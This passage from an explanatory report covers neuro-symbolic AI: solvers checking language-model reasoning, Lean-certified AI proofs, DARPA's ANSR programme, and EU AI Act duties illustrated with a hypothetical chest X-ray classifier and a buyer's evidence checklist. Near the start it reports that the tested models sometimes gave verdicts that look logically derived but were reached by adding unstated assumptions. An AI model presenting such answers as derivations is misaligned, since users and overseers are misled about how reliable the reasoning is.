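The solver reduced unsupported conclusions. In 20.3% of all test cases, Claude's direct answer was that the statement followed when the right answer was "neither". This happened in 3.9% of cases when the solver determined the answer.

Claude's 83% for reasoning about formulas is harder to interpret, because the researchers found that all five models sometimes reported a verdict that the solver did not reach from the same formulas. Such an answer looks like the result of a logical derivation and may well be right, but the model reached it some other way, often by adding unstated assumptions.

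### Proof checkers

Formal checking works far better in mathematics. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Lean is the one most often paired with language models. Someone states a theorem in Lean, the model writes a proof, and Lean either accepts it or reports where it fails so the model can try again. Marra and colleagues name Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as a prominent example of combining neural networks with formal checking.

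When Lean checks a model's proofs, the model can fail thousands of times without doing harm, because Lean rejects the failed attempts. Nobody has to trust the model or know how it found a proof that Lean accepts.

Lean's library also defines numbers and polynomials exactly, unlike pedestrians, which no formula defines, so no network has to recognise them in raw data. People only have to check that the theorem, as written in Lean, means what they intend, though they can still get this wrong. For example, Lean's library sets 1/0 equal to 0 so that every division has a value. Lean therefore accepts a proof that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, which mathematicians would ordinarily call false. But a theorem and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so experts can check them line by line.

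A recent example is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2008. It concerns polynomials whose variables are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this one:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ always changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.04 / 2 = 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02.

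The conjecture is that if the value of such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it, however many bits there are. That minimum influence may shrink as the polynomial's degree grows, but only like a fixed power of the degree. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer could predict a quantum computer's answer by reading the influential bits one after another. A quantum computer therefore couldn't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

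In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Its research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had found the proof on the third day of a run, and Lean accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he had not yet understood the proof, but believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it.

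Aaronson had reason to value the certificate. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, he had reported an earlier 19-page proof by two mathematicians that he thought looked approachable and clear, but it turned out to be wrong. Lean would have rejected a proof with such a gap.

A certificate covers only the theorem, so people can still misinterpret it. Aaronson complains about a widely read post that took the result to mean the end of "quantum supremacy", the hope that quantum computers will outperform ordinary ones. The theorem does not imply this. It does not affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers, because that algorithm relies on a repeating pattern and not on random input.

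Checkers matter more as models produce more mathematics than people can read. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results at once. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), only some had Lean certificates, and people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. In November, Anthropic's models produced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Reading it at one line per second would take about 200 days without a break.

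### Do models need explicit symbols?

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that many tasks do not require explicit symbolic reasoning. Current models write out intermediate steps, test them and correct their own mistakes. Kempt and Lavie think this deserves to be called reasoning, even if it only imitates how people think aloud. They concede that it is brittle, which they attribute to the models' lack of common sense and grounding in the world.

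Some of the evidence above supports them. Claude did better on contracts when it reasoned about the formulas itself than when the solver decided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised more than three times as many valid answers as the AWS service. A neural model also found the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and Lean checked it.

Marra and colleagues reply that symbolic methods are already central to how developers build frontier models. These models use solvers and proof checkers while they work, and developers use the same tools to generate feedback during training. Kempt and Lavie themselves describe one such training method, which rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct. A model that reasons without a solver may therefore have been trained with feedback from one.

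The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because finding an answer is different from guaranteeing that it is correct. There is now overwhelming evidence that neural models can find answers in mathematics. But if a model decides 10,000 refund claims with 99% accuracy, about 100 decisions are wrong, and the airline can't tell which ones without checking. When a solver decides the claims, errors in translating the policy into formal rules cause wrong decisions that follow a pattern. For example, a misplaced bracket can wrongly grant a refund to every passenger who accepted another flight after a cancellation. This could cost the airline more than 100 scattered errors, but once someone notices, moving the bracket corrects all of those cases at once.

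## Assurance: what regulators and buyers could ask for

A misplaced bracket is easy to correct once somebody finds it, but an airline that buys a refund checker may never look at the formula. Buyers and regulators mostly have to judge a system by what its maker shows them. Explicit rules appeal to them because they can read a rule, dispute it and compare it with the law, which they cannot do with a network's weights.

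European lawmakers have much the same concerns about AI as neuro-symbolic researchers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency as risks specific to AI.

### Public programmes

In its call for proposals for the Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 2022) gave two reasons why highly autonomous machines were still out of reach. Systems that learn from data lacked transparency and robustness, and needed unsustainable amounts of data and computing power. Systems built on symbolic reasoning could be assured, but couldn't cope with real-world uncertainty.

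ANSR is an attempt to combine the strengths of both. The call, as copied on GovAlpha, is for hybrid algorithms that start with some prior knowledge and learn more, evidence-based ways to judge whether they are safe, and trials on military tasks. The research institute SRI has $5.4 million of the funding. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* gives the programme's definition of a trustworthy system, which begins with robustness to changes that experts in the field would expect and to deliberate attacks, so a system that only obeys its rules would not meet it.

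DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the selected teams. In it, the programme manager, Alvaro Velasquez, describes trust as confidence in a system's ability "to perform an underspecified task". This standard is awkward for rules, because a rule covers only what somebody has specified. Both announcements predate the teams' work, so they are evidence of DARPA's hopes, not of results.

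The manufacturing project that the US Department of Energy funds through its Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI, is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, Penn State reported no results but described two case studies, one on inspecting welds at a small Pennsylvania manufacturer and one on redistributing work along an assembly line at General Motors. The researchers expect a system that works at both companies to work at companies of any size. Two cases are limited evidence for that, especially since the two companies will use the system for different jobs.

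The project will measure energy use before and after the tools arrive, which is useful but doesn't test the system's explanations. Welding is unusually well suited to testing them. If the system attributes tiny holes in a weld to moving the electrode too fast, a welder can slow it down and see whether the holes disappear. The team could then compare how often the system's advice works with how often an experienced welder's does.

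### Who has to comply, and when

The EU AI Act places its main duties on makers of "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, or systems that are regulated products or safety components of them, if the product needs an outside assessment. Many medical devices belong to the second group.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

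The car from the earlier examples mostly falls outside these duties. For cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to the laws on those products, which are to adopt similar ones in due course. A better example here is software that sorts chest X-rays. Suppose it has two concepts, "rib fracture" and "collapsed lung", and a rule of the same form as the car's:

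K = (fracture ∨ collapsed lung) ⇔ urgent

The maker trained the system only on X-rays labelled "urgent" or "routine". We can assume it counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment.

If the maker sells the first copy before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Makers of neuro-symbolic systems advertise how easily they can rewrite K, but it isn't clear whether rewriting K would count as a significant change. A hospital that buys the software in 2027 should therefore ask for evidence itself.

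### The duties one by one

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the maker to write technical documentation before it sells the system and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the system's general logic, the assumptions behind its design, how its components feed into each other, how the training data was labelled, and signed test reports. The X-ray company can state part of its logic exactly, in one line, which the maker of an ordinary network can't do. An attentive reader would also notice from the section on labelling that nobody had marked the fractures.

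The most useful item in Annex IV may be the requirement that the maker explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the particular system. A company that advertises readable reasons but measures only the accuracy of its labels would find its metrics hard to justify.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. It lists what each entry must contain only for remote biometric identification, so an ordinary network could probably comply by logging the image, the time and the output. The X-ray software can also log the concepts and the rule, which is more than the law requires, though the recorded reason can still be false. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that system logs aren't enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight.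 In a hospital, the log would also have to show whether a radiologist looked at the reason and what she did next.

Under Article 13, the people who use the system must be able to interpret its output. The instructions must also state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could change that. Concepts and rules help with interpretation as long as the concepts are right. If the software reports a fracture when the patient has a collapsed lung, a doctor who trusts it will examine the ribs first, and might have done better with no explanation. K does not help identify the circumstances that could change accuracy. The maker has to test the software on images from a different X-ray machine to find out whether that machine lowers the accuracy.

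Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Visible concepts give them something to check, although the experiments with human users found modest benefits and some over-trust. The override requirement also means that a constraint layer must apply to the software's output and not to the radiologist's decision. Otherwise, a radiologist couldn't mark an X-ray showing only a tumour as urgent, because K allows "urgent" only for a fracture or a collapsed lung.

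Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, as well as resistance to attacks such as corrupted training data. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and a shield could be part of such a plan. For the X-ray software, a simple rule could send every blurred image to a radiologist. But the article gives no figure for appropriate accuracy and does not require measuring concepts as well as labels. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

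Checklists don't necessarily fill the gap. *Article 15*, a guide to demonstrating compliance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no questions about whether the maker has documented accuracy and error rates and whether it has completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. The X-ray company could truthfully answer yes to both without ever testing a concept.

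Article 9, on risk management, is more useful to an assessor. It requires makers to address reasonably foreseeable risks and to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand. Researchers have described reasoning shortcuts in print since 2023, so a maker that trains on labels alone can hardly call a wrong grounding unforeseeable. Probabilistic thresholds also suit these systems well, because the maker may be able to prove that the output obeys K but can only offer measured error rates for the concepts.

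### Checking the parts and the whole

Independent organisations called notified bodies carry out the outside assessments. The European Union has introduced codes that specify which technologies each body is competent to assess. One code covers symbolic AI and expert systems, and another covers machine learning on images and video. There is also a code for emerging technologies that the others don't cover, but no code names hybrids.

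A body that holds the first two codes might give the rules to one team and the network to another. The first team would find K consistent and medically sensible, and the second would find that the software labels nearly all X-rays correctly. Unless someone is assigned to compare the network's "fracture" output with actual fractures, both teams could approve a system that confuses fractures with collapsed lungs.

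Renkhoff and colleagues, who include ANSR's manager Velasquez, found no earlier survey on testing hybrid systems. Because existing methods don't suit every hybrid, they suggested building a dedicated testing framework, perhaps starting with the common combination of deep networks and knowledge graphs.

In one design, a network works alone most of the time and calls a symbolic program when it recognises a suitable problem, such as finding the shortest path through a maze. A proof about the program applies only when the network calls it, so a tester would also have to measure how often the network fails to call it when it should.

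Renkhoff and colleagues are optimistic about using the symbolic part to test the neural part's predictions. That wouldn't work for the X-ray software, because its K, like the car's basic rule, permits every combination of concepts.

Agiollo and Omicini, in *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, argue that the interaction between a hybrid's neural and symbolic parts needs its own evaluation. They rewrite each of the EU's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, which they think assume a black box, to fit hybrids. For robustness, an evaluator would check whether the rules make the network more stable and how much of the rules' verifiability remains after the two are combined. Data quality would include the quality of the rules. For transparency, the evaluator would measure how much more transparent the hybrid is than its neural part alone, instead of assuming an improvement.

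They also describe symbolic methods as trustworthy by design, in principle. This seems too generous, since a car following a readable rule can still drive into a flooded underpass. But their main argument applies exactly to the X-ray software, where the fault lies in the connection between a sensible rule and an accurate classifier.

### A system that passes

Suppose the maker tests the software on 1,000 X-rays, of which 120 show only a fracture, 60 only a collapsed lung, 20 both and 800 neither. The network has merged the two concepts, so it reports a fracture for either condition and never reports a collapsed lung. It also misses four of the 120 patients who have only a fracture, and reports a fracture in 16 of the 800 who have neither condition.

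| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Outputs that obey K | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Correct labels | 980 of 1,000 (98%) |
| Correct answers to "is there a fracture?" | 920 of 1,000 (92%) |
| Correct answers to "is there a collapsed lung?" | 920 of 1,000 (92%) |
| Fractures found | 136 of 140 (97%) |
| Collapsed lungs found | 0 of 80 (0%) |

A vendor could truthfully advertise full compliance, 98% label accuracy and 92% concept accuracy. The concept accuracy is high only because the network always answers "no" when asked whether a patient has a collapsed lung, and 920 of the patients don't have one. If the hospital later adds a rule that alerts the chest team to every collapsed lung, the team will never get an alert.

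### What a buyer could request

The buyer could ask the maker for six kinds of evidence.

1. The complete list of rules, and when the system enforces each one. A rule may apply to every output, only during training, or only when the network calls a symbolic program. The maker should also explain what happens if the solver runs out of time, and whether a person can override the result.

2. Accuracy for each concept as well as for the labels. This should include the share of real cases that the system finds and the share of its reports that are correct. Of the 212 fractures that the X-ray software reports, only 136 are real. The people who annotate the test images shouldn't see the software's answers first.

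3. The number of reasoning shortcuts that the rules and training data allow, along with the assumptions behind the count. The X-ray rule allows 26, like the car's, even if the training data include every combination. Some counting tools leave out merged concepts, so a low number from one of them wouldn't rule out the fault in this example.

4. Test results under named changes, such as portable X-ray machines, images of children, and patients with both conditions. The buyer and the maker should agree on the thresholds before the tests. If the software finds the collapsed lung in all of 60 images from a portable machine, the hospital can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such cases on that machine.

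5. The name of whoever maintains the rules, with the date of the last review and a record of changes. After each change to K, the maker should repeat the concept tests, because a concept that did no harm under the old rule may be dangerous under the new one.

6. A plan for checking the system in use. Annex IV already requires a plan for monitoring after the sale, and the buyer can ask that it include comparing the logged reasons with the X-rays for a random sample of decisions, including correct ones.

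The maker may refuse some of these requests, for instance because it considers its rules a trade secret. The hospital can still test the software itself by running it on ten old X-rays on which its radiologists have confirmed a collapsed lung and checking which concepts it reports. Software that finds 95% of collapsed lungs would almost certainly find at least eight of the ten, while the software in this example would find none.
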